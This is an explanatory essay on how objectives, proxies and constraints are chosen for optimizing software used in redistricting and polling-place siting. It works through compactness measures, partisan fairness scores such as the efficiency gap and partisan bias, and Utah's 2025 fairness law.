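# Handing civic planning to optimizing software: how objectives for districts, polling places and public services are chosen and contested

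## What an optimizing planner does and who sets its objective

Governets use optimizing software to draw electoral districts, choose polling places and route school buses. The software scores plans with a formula and searches for one that scores as well as possible. People have to write that formula, which is hard because the aims of public planning, such as fair representation or an equal chance to vote, are not numerical, and people who agree on an aim may still disagree about how to measure it. Someone who would have written the formula differently may therefore consider the plan wrong even if the software made no errors.

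### The parts of a planning problem

Suppose a county must open one polling place for 1,000 voters who live along a straight road: 600 at km 0, 300 at km 2 and 100 at km 10.

The *decision variables* are the things the planner may change. The only one here is the position of the polling place, but real problems have far more. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) uses one yes-or-no variable for each site that might open and another for each pairing of a neighborhood with a site. For New York City, that comes to more than 200 million variables.

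The *objective function* is the formula that the planner tries to maximize or minimize. The county might choose to minimize the average distance to the polls. The best site is then km 0, where 600 people have no distance to travel, 300 travel 2 km and 100 travel 10 km, for an average of 1.6 km. Moving the site up the road would lengthen 600 trips and shorten at most 400, so the average would rise. But the county might prefer to minimize the longest trip. The best site is then km 5, halfway between the two ends, where nobody travels more than 5 km and the average is 4.4 km.

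Minimizing the average distance, as Horton and colleagues point out, tends to leave some residents many miles from the service, while minimizing the maximum ignores everyone else's travel. On this road, moving the site from km 0 to km 5 shortens the trip by 5 km each way for 100 people, but lengthens it by 5 km for 600 people and by 1 km for the 300 at km 2. Someone who believes that no voter should live too far from the polls, whatever happens to the others, will accept that tradeoff, but someone who counts every kilometer equally will not. *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* (2022), a study of polling places in Florida and North Carolina, treats the first principle as fairness to individuals. Calculation can't show which of them is right. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, thought this was true of social problems in general, and that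 talk of "optimal solutions" makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". Choosing an objective function is one way to impose such qualifications.

A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, however well it scores otherwise. Some constraints are physical, but others depend on judgment as much as the objective does. If the county requires that nobody travel more than 8 km and then minimizes the average distance, the site goes at km 2.

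The county could also score each site on both measures, as *w* times the farthest trip plus (1 − *w*) times the average. The *weight* *w* sets how much each measure counts relative to the other.

| Site | Average trip | Farthest trip | What selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 | 1.6 km | 10 km | Lowest average, or *w* below 1/6 |
| km 2 | 2.0 km | 8 km | Lowest average with an 8 km limit, or *w* between 1/6 and 4/9 |
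| km 5 | 4.4 km | 5 km | Shortest farthest trip, or *w* above 4/9 |
| km 6 | 5.2 km | 6 km | Nothing: km 5 is better on both measures |

Raising *w* from 0.44 to 0.45 moves the polling place 3 km, a shift that can't be predicted from the two numbers alone. Horton and colleagues note that such a weight has no ready interpretation, except that a larger one makes the farthest trip matter more. Becker and Solomon, in *Redistricting algorithms*, a survey of methods for drawing districts by computer, call the choice of weights "expressly human" and caution that a small adjustment can have drastic consequences.

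The county can rule out km 6 without settling on any weight. The plans that remain after all such exclusions form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of plans that cannot improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. On this road it runs from km 0 to km 5. How much the frontier narrows the choice depends on what one compares. Walsh (2025), in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, compares distances person by person and calls a site efficient if no move brings one person nearer without taking another farther away. By that test, every point between the first voter at km 0 and the last at km 10 is on the frontier.

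The *data* here are the head counts and the distances, and somebody has to decide whom to count. Suppose 350 of the 600 people at km 0 are students, and officials decide that they belong on the rolls of their home counties. The site with the lowest average distance is then at km 2. Districting requires the same kind of choice among total population, voting-age population, population without noncitizens, and registered or actual voters. Weaver and Hess, two industrial researchers in Delaware, warned in an early proposal, *A Procedure for Nonpartisan Districting* (1963), that this choice can considerably affect the final pattern of representation.

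The last part is the *solver*, the method that searches for a plan. Anyone can solve the road problem with a pencil, but drawing districts is much harder. Becker and Solomon report more than 706 trillion ways to divide a nine-by-nine grid into nine connected districts of nine squares each. Except under the simplest scores, they found no method that can handle maps of realistic size and guarantee the best plan. A plan that its makers call optimal is therefore often only the best one their search found, and a rival may find a better one using the same formula.

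The full written instruction to a planner is its *specification*: objective, constraints, weights, data and any limits on what the program may do.

### Three ways a proxy goes wrong

The county cares whether people can vote, and it uses distance as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that goal. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies to such substitutions the tests that social scientists use for any measurement. Its examples suggest three different failures, which call for different repairs.

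A proxy can measure the goal badly. Some US health systems used software to identify the patients with the greatest need for extra care, and the software used the cost of care as a proxy for need. But cost also reflects access to care, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs. Jacobs and Wallach report that in one such model, only 18 percent of the patients identified were Black. Distance can be a poor proxy too, because a 10 km trip to vote is harder for someone who depends on a bus that does not run on election day than for someone with a car. Travel time by the transport people actually have would be a better measure, and people could adopt it without changing their minds about the goal.

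A proxy can also leave out part of the goal. Income alone is a poor measure of social and economic standing because it omits wealth, education and occupation, so a wealthy artist with a small income would rank too low. Distance to the polls omits the length of the queue, the opening hours and the steps at the door. A planner that minimizes only distance will rate a site with no queue and a site with a three-hour queue equally if both are the same distance from voters. The remedy is to add another criterion, which also needs a weight.

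The remaining failure is that using a proxy can favor one view when people disagree about the goal itself. Average distance and farthest distance are both accurate measures, and better data would not reconcile them because they reflect different ideas of equal access. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes over how to measure an agreed idea from disputes over which idea to adopt. They argue that people should debate the second kind as questions of values, not through mathematics that those affected may be unable to follow.

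The line between the two can be hard to see. Squaring the distances before adding them up looks like a technical refinement, and few voters would think to question it. Weaver and Hess explained it with two people who live two miles apart and want a road that could run halfway between them or past one of their houses. Their total travel to the road is two miles either way, but the squares add up to 2 for the halfway road and 4 for the other, so squaring breaks the tie in favor of sharing the burden. Weaver and Hess thought this intuitively better, and perhaps it is, but it is a judgment about how to distribute the burden, built into a standard statistical technique. For the 1,000 voters, the lowest sum of squares gives a fourth answer, a polling place at km 1.6, with an average trip of 1.92 km and a farthest trip of 8.4 km.

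*Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning* (2025) compares the two versions on real school boundaries and shows the same effect. With plain distance, several census tracts were assigned to an office across the I-405 freeway, so households there faced long trips. Squaring the distance removed those assignments and reduced extreme trips overall, but it lengthened the median trip for every demographic group.

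### The computer as neutral arbiter

The first serious attempts to draw districts by computer also used squared distance as the objective. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the US Supreme Court allowed federal courts to hear challenges to state legislative districts. A court that struck down a map might then have to draw a new one itself, and any map it drew would help one party or the other.

Becker and Solomon quote the economist William Vickrey, who had already argued in 1961 that fairness had to lie in the procedure because no criterion existed for judging whether a result was fair. Vickrey wanted a process that left no room for human choice once it was running and whose results nobody could predict in detail when choosing it.

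Weaver and Hess built a program close to this. It started from guesses at the centers of the districts and assigned census areas to those centers so as to minimize the summed squared distances, while keeping populations nearly equal. It then recalculated the centers and repeated the assignment until nothing changed. They used the sum to measure compactness, or how regular and concentrated a district is. They borrowed the core of the method from the business problem of assigning customers' orders to warehouses at the lowest freight cost. They tried about 20 sets of starting guesses for rural Sussex County, Delaware, and the best plan had six districts within roughly 1 percent of equal population. In 1965 Hess and colleagues reported in *Nonpartisan Political Redistricting by Computer* that federal courts had received a computer plan for possible use in Delaware and had asked for computer districts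 in Connecticut.

A program without party data cannot aim at a partisan result, but it can still produce one, and a person still picks the formula. Edward Forrest, who worked for a software company, was therefore wrong to conclude in 1964 that because a computer does not know how to gerrymander (to draw lines for partisan advantage), its map "can't be anything but unbiased". Weaver and Hess were more careful. They listed the decisions that must come before any line-drawing, such as the size of the legislature, the population to count and the county lines to respect, and they conceded that someone might still have to choose among the remaining maps.

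Others at the time saw the difficulty too. In *Law, computing and redistricting in the 1960s*, Steingart recounts how the political scientist Alfred de Grazia imagined a machine that would print millions of maps with equal populations, then asked which of them anyone should choose. Stuart Nagel, also a political scientist, published a program in 1965 that could include past votes in its score, which let users favor a party. Chandler Stevens, a Massachusetts legislator, told a redistricting committee that a computer could bring districts within 1 percent of equal population, and that very different maps would all pass this test. The committee took up the first point and ignored the second, and the maps it then considered were the least compact. By Steingart's account, equal population had gone from an indicator of fairness to a goal in itself by the end of the decade.

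Vickrey's condition that nobody should foresee the outcome has probably held up worst, because anyone with a fast computer can now run a proposed formula and see the resulting map before deciding whether to support it.

### Who makes each choice

If the formula cannot be neutral, it matters who writes it and on whose behalf. Political scientists describe representative government as a chain of delegation, in which each person or body acts for the one before and answers to it. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries, follows the chain from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. An optimizing planner lengthens the chain because officials delegate to technical experts, who then delegate to software.

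Ireland is a useful case because the law sets explicit requirements and the Electoral Commission, an independent body, still draws the constituencies by hand. In *Constituency Optimisation Through Hamiltonian Representation Of Mandates (COTHROM)*, Campion, Fenlon and colleagues (2026) worked out what a computer would need to draw them. The Constitution requires at least three members for each constituency and, "so far as it is practicable", the same ratio of members to population everywhere. In 2022 the legislature set a range of 171 to 181 seats and a maximum of five per constituency, and told the Commission to avoid breaching county boundaries "as far as practicable". These aims can conflict, because a map that respects county boundaries may need more unequal ratios. Neither the Constitution nor the 2022 law ranks them, so the Commission uses its judgment to balance them after a public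 consultation.

Campion and colleagues split what is left into a computational question, how to find a map that minimizes a given weighted sum, and a normative one, which weights to use. Many choices fall between the two. The law does not define a breach of a county boundary, so they had to. Their formula finds the county that supplies most of a constituency's electoral divisions (the smallest units on the map) and counts the divisions from other counties. An earlier version counted the breaches themselves, but they dropped it because the resulting maps respected county lines poorly. They also made the penalties linear, so slipping from 5 to 10 percent under-representation adds the same penalty as slipping from 10 to 15. These decisions are sensible and openly explained, but any of them could change which map scores best. No legislator or commissioner made them, and the researchers acknowledge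 that validating one definition of a breach over another would require working with the Commission.

They mapped the range of best compromises between the aims instead of fixing the weights. This raised the legal question of whether a law that states its aims in formally equal terms allows unequal weights if the best compromise requires them, which the law's text does not settle.

Formally, voters and legislators choose the aims and the hard limits, the agency chooses the weights and the data, and the experts choose the proxies and the solver. The software chooses none of these. In practice, each group also decides whatever the group above it left vague. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), which examines how a broad business goal became a task for data scientists, describes this translation as "a negotiated outcome". The people negotiating may not think of themselves as making policy.

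Accountability also works differently at the last link. Voters can remove a legislator and a minister can question an official, but the people who wrote a program have to answer for it, and they can do that only if they disclose the specification. Forrest's employer kept the details of his program secret. Nagel gave his away, but sharing the code did not guarantee that anyone would explain the criteria. In November 1965 William Below, an analyst who had adapted Nagel's program for the California Assembly, described it to the committee responsible for redistricting. Asked what criteria the program used, Below replied, in Steingart's account, that the "mathematical plan is the best plan".

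## Choosing geometric criteria for electoral districts

Most rules for drawing electoral districts concern populations, borders and shapes, not how people vote. Four are common across the United States: districts should have nearly equal populations, be contiguous, be compact, and split as few counties or towns as possible. A district is contiguous if someone could walk from any point in it to any other without leaving. *Political Districting without Geography* (Benadè, Ho-Nguyen and Hooker, 2021) reports that 34 states require contiguity and 31 require compactness.

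Even the simplest of these rules needs a definition before a program can use it. Equal population needs a tolerance, which was 1 percent in *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* (2025). Contiguity needs a rule for islands, and Campion and colleagues, working on Irish constituencies, joined each island to the mainland where its ferry lands. They found that enforcing contiguity at every step interfered with the search, so they instead penalized non-contiguous maps in the score. For County Cork, they then discarded any map that still had a disconnected constituency.

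County splits are harder to measure. *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles* (Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay, 2025) counts the districts that a county touches beyond the first, so a county in four districts adds three to the total and a county wholly inside one district adds nothing. Campion and colleagues' formula counts areas outside a constituency's main county. When their program put all of County Longford into a constituency with Westmeath, the formula treated the whole of Longford as a breach, whereas the American method would have counted no split in Longford.

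### The case for ignoring party and race

*Trade-Offs in Fair Redistricting* (Schutzman, 2020) describes the idea behind geometric criteria as procedural neutrality, meaning that whoever draws the districts should not consider sensitive facts about the residents, such as their race or party. One advantage is that opponents can check compliance by counting the towns each plan splits and get the same answer, even though they may never agree on what a fair election result would be. A proportional result can also be out of reach. Republicans win about 35 percent of the statewide vote in Massachusetts, which would entitle them to three of nine congressional seats under proportional representation, but they are spread so evenly across the state that a mapmaker would struggle to draw even one district with a reliable Republican majority.

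The main objection to compact districts is that they can combine fragments of several communities, leaving a minority too small in every district to elect anyone. Schutzman cites an argument that mixing communities is healthy because it encourages coalitions. But the 1982 amendments to the federal Voting Rights Act and later court opinions prohibited fragmenting minorities in this way, as Schutzman noted in 2020. A planner without racial data can't detect when it is doing so.

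### Measuring compactness

State laws that require compactness seldom define it precisely, as Tapp notes in *Revisiting Compactness for District Plans* (2025). A planner needs a numerical measure of compactness, and three are in common use.

The *Polsby-Popper score* compares a district's area with its perimeter:

4π × area / perimeter²

The *Polsby-Popper score* is 4π times a district's area, divided by the square of its perimeter. A circle scores 1, the maximum. A square with sides of length *s* scores 4π*s*² / 16*s*², or π/4, which is about 0.785. The *Reock score* is the district's area divided by the area of the smallest circle that encloses it. A circle again scores 1, and a square scores about 0.637. The third measure counts *cut edges*, the pairs of neighboring precincts that end up in different districts. A plan with fewer cut edges is more compact.

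These measures penalize different things. The Polsby-Popper score is very sensitive to ragged borders, so a district may score badly only because it follows a coastline. Schutzman drew a circle with a jagged edge that scored 0.07, the same as a district from a computer-drawn plan for Pennsylvania. The Reock score is largely unaffected by a jagged edge but penalizes long, thin shapes. The number of cut edges depends on the precincts, so it rises if officials divide precincts into smaller ones, even if no district line moves.

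City precincts are small and tightly packed, so even a short line through a city cuts many edges. Tapp generated 50,000 maps of North Carolina's congressional districts with a program that favored short pieces of boundary. These maps had better Polsby-Popper scores than maps from the standard program but more cut edges, and their district lines tended to run through cities. The choice of measure can therefore affect whether a city stays whole, which may matter a great deal to a party whose voters live there.

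Compactness measures usually agree. Across seven states, Tapp and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.91 between Polsby-Popper scores and cut edges (negative because fewer cuts are better) and 0.73 between Polsby-Popper and Reock scores. But disputes are about particular maps, and the measures can disagree on those. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) compares New Hampshire's five Executive Council districts with an ensemble, a large set of computer-drawn plans that meet stated rules. The enacted plan's Polsby-Popper score was typical of the ensemble, but the plan had many more cut edges than most of the others. In Iowa, the enacted congressional map ranked below an earlier proposal on three of four compactness metrics. Whoever evaluates a map must also decide whether to judge it by its average district or its worst one.

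### One electorate, three maps

Suppose a square state has 16 precincts with equal areas and populations, and must divide them into four districts of four precincts each. Party X has 80 percent of the vote in a city of six precincts and 10 percent elsewhere, or 36 percent overall.

| X's vote (%) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Row 2 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
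| Row 3 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The state could use its four quadrants, four columns or four rows as districts. In all three plans, the districts are contiguous and have equal populations.

| Plan | Polsby-Popper | Reock | Cut edges | X's vote by district (%) | Seats for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrants | 0.785 | 0.637 | 8 | 80, 45, 10, 10 | 1 |
| Columns | 0.503 | 0.300 | 12 | 62.5, 62.5, 10, 10 | 2 |
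| Rows | 0.503 | 0.300 | 12 | 45, 45, 45, 10 | 0 |

Party X wins half the seats if the districts are columns and none if they are rows. The two plans score the same on any measure based only on shape, because one is the other rotated by 90 degrees. A state that required only a Polsby-Popper score of at least 0.5 would let its mapmaker choose either plan.

If the state maximizes the score instead, it gets the quadrants. A square of four precincts has a perimeter of 8 and every other connected shape of four has a perimeter of 10, so no other plan scores as high. X then wins one of the four seats, the closest possible result to its 36 percent of the vote.

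That result is partly luck. If the city were one column further right, filling columns 2 and 3, the vertical line between the quadrants would split it in half. X would then have 45 percent in each of the top two quadrants and 27.5 percent in each of the bottom two, so it would win no seats. The scores, the rule and X's total vote would be unchanged. Column-shaped districts would still give X two seats.

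### Compactness and the party with rural support

In many democracies one party is strong in cities and its rival in the countryside, so a geometric rule may repeatedly favor the same side. Borodin, Lev and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Little House (Seat) on the Prairie*, using precinct-level presidential results from Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Wisconsin. Denser precincts voted more Democratic in all three states.

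The researchers required contiguous districts within 0.5 percent of equal population and searched for compact plans by simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. Each change usually merged two neighboring districts and divided them again. The researchers maximized the average Polsby-Popper score and, in separate runs, the convex hull score, which is a district's area divided by the area of the smallest shape without dents that contains it. They also examined compact maps that other people had drawn using other measures. To measure bias, they shifted the vote evenly across all districts so that a party's vote share ran from 40 to 60 percent, then averaged the gap between its share of seats and its share of votes over that range.

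Every compact plan in every state favored the Republicans, by about 10 percent on average in Pennsylvania. The objective contained no party data, so the advantage came from where people live. A compact district in Philadelphia holds far more Democrats than the party needs to win it, and the extra votes don't win the party any more seats.

The compact plans were still less biased than most of the maps in use. North Carolina's 2011 map had a Republican bias of 17 percent, more than twice that of any compact plan, and its 2016 replacement had a bias of 11 percent. A compactness objective would therefore have helped North Carolina's Democrats but left them short of proportional representation. Borodin and colleagues found nearly proportional plans in each state by searching for them directly, but these were less compact. Pennsylvania's had an average Polsby-Popper score of 0.26, compared with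 0.44 for the most compact plan and 0.16 for the state's 2011 map.

Three states and two elections are limited evidence for a general rule, and a larger study had mixed results. Tapp and colleagues built 315 ensembles of 20,000 plans each for the congressional and state legislative districts of seven states. Some of their settings produced more compact plans or kept more counties whole. Changing the settings shifted the average number of Democratic seats by at most 0.74, in a chamber of 120 seats. The changes helped Democrats in some states and hurt them in others.

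These results are compatible because Borodin and colleagues compared compact plans with proportional representation, while Tapp and colleagues compared more compact plans with less compact ones. The urban party could win less than its proportional share of seats under both kinds of plan, without doing consistently better under either.

Tapp and colleagues also explain why the direction might vary. If every district stretched in thin strips across the whole state, a party with 45 percent of the statewide vote would have about 45 percent in each district and win none. As districts become more compact, some fall within the party's strongholds and it wins seats. But if they become compact enough to pack its voters together, it may start to lose seats again, at a point that depends on the state.

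### Proportional seats or close races

Compactness had a more consistent effect on competition. In nearly all the states and chambers that Tapp and colleagues studied, plans that were more compact or split fewer counties had wider winning margins. People who want close elections may therefore object to a compactness rule even if it favors neither party. Yet close elections conflict with proportional representation, and Benadè and colleagues show that they would do so even if a mapmaker could put any voter in any district.

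Suppose the smaller of two parties has 48 percent of the vote in a state with ten equal districts, all won by the same margin. If that margin is 20 points, every district splits 60 to 40, and the party averages 48 percent by winning four districts and losing six. It gets 40 percent of the seats, not far below its share of the vote. If the districts are more competitive, with a margin of 8 points, each splits 54 to 46, and the party averages 48 percent only if it wins a quarter of them.

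In general, if the parties are Δ apart statewide and δ apart in every district, the smaller party's share of the seats is

½ × (1 − Δ/δ)

Here Δ is 4 points. As δ shrinks toward 4, the smaller party's share of districts falls to zero, because every district then has about the same partisan split as the whole state.

Benadè and colleagues avoid the conflict by letting margins differ between districts. The smaller party can narrowly win four of the ten districts, narrowly lose four and lose the other two by 20 points. It still has 48 percent of the vote and 40 percent of the seats, and eight districts are now close. They suggest an objective along the lines of making representation as proportional as possible while requiring a minimum number of close districts for each party and capping the margin in the rest.

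This works on paper, but a small swing in the vote can undo the proportional result. If the eight close districts are near ties, a one-point shift toward the smaller party in every district gives it eight of the ten seats, and a one-point shift away gives it none. The objective would need to score plans over a range of plausible elections, as Borodin and colleagues did, and then much of the conflict between proportionality and competition would return. None of these calculations involve shape, so a planner told only to draw compact districts will set the balance between the two goals without anyone having chosen it.

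### Do blind criteria limit manipulation?

A defender of blind criteria can accept all of this and still argue that any advantage geography gives one party is unintended, and that a rule about shapes at least makes it harder to draw a map for partisan ends. Whether the rule has that effect depends on how it uses compactness.

District plans usually have to meet a minimum level of compactness. Borodin and colleagues tested how well such a minimum limits gerrymandering by searching for the most compact plan that still gave a party a chosen number of seats. Stricter minimums reduced the number of seats either party could win with its votes, but only when they were well above the compactness of the maps in use. In North Carolina, for example, the researchers drew a map that was more compact than the existing one and in which Republicans won all 13 districts with just under 50 percent of the vote.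 Averaged over all levels of required compactness, Republicans could gain about 10 percent more than Democrats from a deliberate gerrymander in Pennsylvania and North Carolina, and about 4 percent more in Wisconsin.

Missouri's courts applied such a constraint to the congressional map that Republican legislators passed in 2025. It replaced the map they had passed in 2022 and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Missouri Supreme Court Upholds GOP's Mid-Decade Redistricting* (2026), dismantled a Democrat's district around Kansas City. Opponents argued that the new map broke the state's compactness rule. The Missouri Times' *Missouri Supreme Court Upholds State's New Congressional Map* reports that experts for both sides relied heavily on Reock and Polsby-Popper scores, and that the trial court found the map at least as compact as the 2012 and 2022 maps. The state supreme court upheld that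 ruling in May 2026.

The challengers faced a "heavy burden", according to the trial court's *Order and Judgment* (2026), so the case might have gone differently under a stricter legal test. Still, a map drawn to unseat an opponent can outscore its predecessors on standard measures of shape. A referendum petition did more to stop this map. In September 2026 the state supreme court barred it from the November election and ordered a public vote on it, as Scripps News reported in *Missouri court blocks Trump-backed US House map* (2026), and the US Supreme Court declined to restore the map.

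The defender's case is stronger if compactness is the objective and the state must adopt the best-scoring plan. The mapmaker then has little freedom, though whoever picks the measure still has some. In the grid example, a rule that districts must run from north to south mentions neither party nor race, yet it gains X two seats. Choosing among the standard measures has less effect because they usually agree, and Borodin and colleagues' compact plans all favored the same party. A seat or two might still depend on the choice, and legislatures that don't define "compact" leave that choice to expert witnesses, commission staff or software developers.

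The people who choose a geometric measure can first preview the map that each one produces. Borodin and colleagues needed 48 hours on 288 processor cores to optimize each map, which a political party could easily afford. The party could then argue for its favorite on geometric grounds.

Choosing the geometric measure years in advance would help only somewhat, because political geography changes slowly. In North Carolina, the correlation between a precinct's density and its Democratic vote was 0.79 in 2012 and 0.80 in 2016. In Wisconsin it rose from 0.38 to 0.57, so its strength was harder to predict, but it stayed positive.

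A legislature can now look up which party a compactness rule will probably help, so it can no longer call the partisan effect an accident, and saying that the rule doesn't consider party is a weak defense. The legislature may still have good reasons to adopt the rule. Benadè and colleagues mention that compact districts may make it easier for legislators to keep in touch with constituents, and that contorted districts arouse suspicion even when nobody has gerrymandered them. Those reasons have to outweigh the partisan effect.

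### Compactness in Ireland

The choice of measure matters even where nobody suspects manipulation. Irish constituencies have three to five seats each, and voters rank the candidates. In a four-seat constituency, just over a fifth of the vote guarantees a candidate a seat. If the square state were a single four-seat constituency and everyone voted along party lines, X would win one seat with its 36 percent, and there would be no internal boundaries to dispute. Boundaries between constituencies can still affect who wins the last seat in each, but a mapmaker has less to gain.

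The *Electoral Reform Act 2022* (Revised Acts, 2022) directs the Electoral Commission to consider county boundaries, contiguity, physical features, the extent and density of population, and continuity with existing constituencies. It does not mention compactness by name. Campion and colleagues chose to treat compactness as one of the main requirements and to measure it by cut edges.

They then tested the formula on County Cork, which has 20 seats in five constituencies. They held the weight on equal representation at 1, varied the weight on compactness from 0 to 2.5, and collected the plans that made up the Pareto frontier. The Commission's 2023 boundaries were far from that frontier, and the program found maps that were both more compact and closer to equal representation.

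The program ignored rivers, mountains and existing constituencies, which the Commission must consider by law, and the views residents expressed in the public consultation. Campion and colleagues say these omissions partly explain the gap. For example, keeping a mountain valley together may require extra cut edges, which this formula penalizes. The gap therefore does not show that the Commission did a poor job. The gap in equal representation is more significant, because the Constitution requires equality as far as practicable. It would be reasonable to ask the Commission which of its other aims made the more equal maps impracticable.

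Campion and colleagues did not calculate how their maps would change the number of seats each party wins. Anyone proposing to adopt their compactness term would need to do that first, since the Irish parties could run the same calculation.

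## Writing a test of partisan fairness: Utah's 2025 law

A rule about the shape of districts can favor a party even if nobody intends it to, so some states regulate the partisan effect directly. In October 2025 Utah's legislature defined a fair congressional map by formula. A month later a state judge, Dianna Gibson, blocked the formula in *Ruling and Order* (2025). Gibson found that in Utah the formula rejected almost every map a neutral mapmaker would draw, and that most of the maps it approved gave the majority party all four seats. The formula relied on two scores from academic political science, and a simple calculation with four districts is enough to reproduce the problem.

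### Three scores for two maps

Suppose Democrats get 37 percent of the two-party vote in a state with four districts, each with the same turnout. They win one seat under Map A and none under Map B.

| Democratic vote (%) | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 60 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| Map B | 41 | 39 | 35 | 33 |

*Partisan bias* is the gap between a party's share of the seats and half the seats in a hypothetical election where the two parties tie statewide. To calculate it, analysts add the same number of points to the party's vote in every district until its statewide share reaches 50 percent. In this example, Democrats need 13 more points. Their district vote shares in Map A become 73, 43, 43 and 41 percent, so they win one seat in four and fall 25 percentage points short of half. In Map B, their shares become 54, 52, 48 and 46 percent, so they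 win two seats and the bias is zero.

The shift puts a district above 50 percent Democratic only if the district was already more Democratic than the state. A four-district map therefore has zero bias when exactly two of its districts are more Democratic than the state, no matter by how much.

The *mean-median difference* is the gap between a party's average vote share across the districts and its share in the median district. With four districts, the median is halfway between the middle two. Map A has a mean of 37 and a median of 30, a difference of 7 points. Map B's mean and median are both 37, so the difference is zero. A large difference suggests that someone has packed the party's voters into a few districts.

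The *efficiency gap* compares the votes each party wastes, meaning all its votes in districts it loses and its votes beyond a bare majority in districts it wins. Suppose each district has 100 voters. Under Map A, Democrats waste 10 votes in the district they win and 88 in the others, a total of 98. Republicans waste 40 where they lose and 62 where they win, a total of 102. The difference is 4 votes out of 400, or 1 percent in the Democrats' favor. Under Map B, Democrats waste all 148 of their votes and Republicans waste 52, so the gap is 24 percent in the Republicans' favor.

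| | Democratic seats | Partisan bias | Mean-median difference | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1 | 25 points, favors Republicans | 7 points | 1%, favors Democrats |
| Map B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24%, favors Republicans |

The first two scores favor Map B and the third favors Map A, even though all three are calculated correctly. With equal turnout, the efficiency gap is zero when a party's seat share equals twice its vote share minus 50 percentage points. A party with 37 percent of the vote would therefore get 24 percent of the seats, or about one in four. Someone who wants proportional representation can reject this standard because it gives the larger party a bonus. A party with 25 percent of the vote would be entitled to no seats, which is consistent with the warning from the score's inventors that it may not apply where one party regularly wins more than 75 percent of the vote.

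Partisan bias is based on a different idea, that either party should win the same number of seats if it gets the same share of the vote. If vote shares shift by the same amount in every district, Map A elects one Democrat at any statewide Democratic share from just over 27 percent to 57 percent. Map B elects none until Democrats reach 46 percent, and all four once they pass 54. Someone who wants seats to follow swings in opinion could reasonably prefer Map B, provided that such swings happen. If Democrats get about 37 percent at every election, they win no seats under Map B, even though it scores perfectly on partisan bias.

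Scholars call this result the "Utah paradox". It depends on where Utah's Democrats live as well as on arithmetic. Districts that were 51, 38, 34 and 25 percent Democratic would elect a Democrat and have zero bias and a mean-median difference of only 1 point. But Utah's Democrats live mostly in and around Salt Lake City, and a map that keeps them together usually resembles Map A.

### From Proposition 4 to Map C

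In 2018, Utah voters approved Proposition 4, a ballot initiative that created an independent redistricting commission and ranked the neutral criteria for maps, with equal population first, then few splits of towns and counties, then compactness. It also banned maps that "purposefully or unduly" favor a party. To check for this, the Legislature had to use "the best available data and scientific and statistical methods, including measures of partisan symmetry". The initiative did not specify which score to use or set a limit.

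As Gehrke recounts in *A new Supreme Court justice signed the petition to repeal Prop 4* (2026), the Republican-controlled Legislature repealed most of the initiative in 2020 and then adopted a map that divided Salt Lake County among all four districts, each heavily Republican. The League of Women Voters, Mormon Women for Ethical Government and several voters sued, and in 2024 the Utah Supreme Court agreed that the constitution limits the Legislature's power to undo such an initiative. In August 2025 Gibson restored Proposition 4 and struck down the map.

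The Legislature passed two bills on October 6. S.B. 1012 adopted a new map, known as Map C, and S.B. 1011 supplied the missing numbers for the fairness test. To earn a presumption of fairness, a map needed a partisan bias of exactly zero and a mean-median difference of no more than 2 points, and it had to resemble computer-drawn maps that also had zero bias. S.B. 1011 barred judges from considering other measures of favoritism. It applied these tests only to congressional districts, not to the Legislature's own districts, which would have failed the partisan bias test.

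The plaintiffs submitted two maps. They took Map 1 from a set of computer-drawn maps and made minor changes to it. Map 2 was a revision of Map C that split fewer towns and counties. All three maps were about equally compact.

| | Democratic-leaning districts | Partisan bias test | Mean-median difference | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map C | 0 | Pass | 1.45 points | 11.7%, favors Republicans |
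| Map 1 | 1 | Fail | 5.82 points | 2.4%, favors Democrats |
| Map 2 | 1 | Pass | 2.38 points | 0.8%, favors Democrats |

Map C and Map 1 repeat the pattern of Maps B and A. Map 2 is an exception to the paradox because it has a Democratic-leaning district and zero bias, but it exceeded the limit on the mean-median difference by 0.38 points. On November 10, 2025, Gibson issued a preliminary injunction against S.B. 1011 and Map C and ordered the state to use Map 1 in 2026.

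### Ten thousand neutral maps

Much of the evidence came from an ensemble of computer-drawn maps. ReCom is a widely used program for making one, and *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (Gold, 2026) describes its steps. The program treats the state as a network with a link between each pair of neighboring census blocks. It picks two adjacent districts at random and merges them. Then it draws a random *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects every block in the merged area without forming a loop. If cutting one link would leave two pieces with nearly equal populations, the program can adopt those pieces as the new districts. If no link works, it keeps the old map and tries again. The analyst saves maps along the way, and after many steps the map looks little like the first one.

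Jowei Chen, a political scientist who testified for the plaintiffs, used a different sampler for the same purpose. Chen's program applied Proposition 4's neutral criteria in their ranked order, without data on party or race, and produced 10,000 maps. An analyst reads an ensemble by calculating the same quantity for every map and finding where the disputed map falls. In Chen's maps, the least Republican district usually had a Republican vote share of 42 to 46 percent. In Map C, that share was 56.1 percent, higher than in 99.97 percent of the ensemble.

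Of the 10,000 maps, 9,993 had one Democratic-leaning district and seven had none. Only 11 passed the partisan bias test, and six of those gave Republicans every seat. Only six of the 10,000 had a mean-median difference below 2 points.

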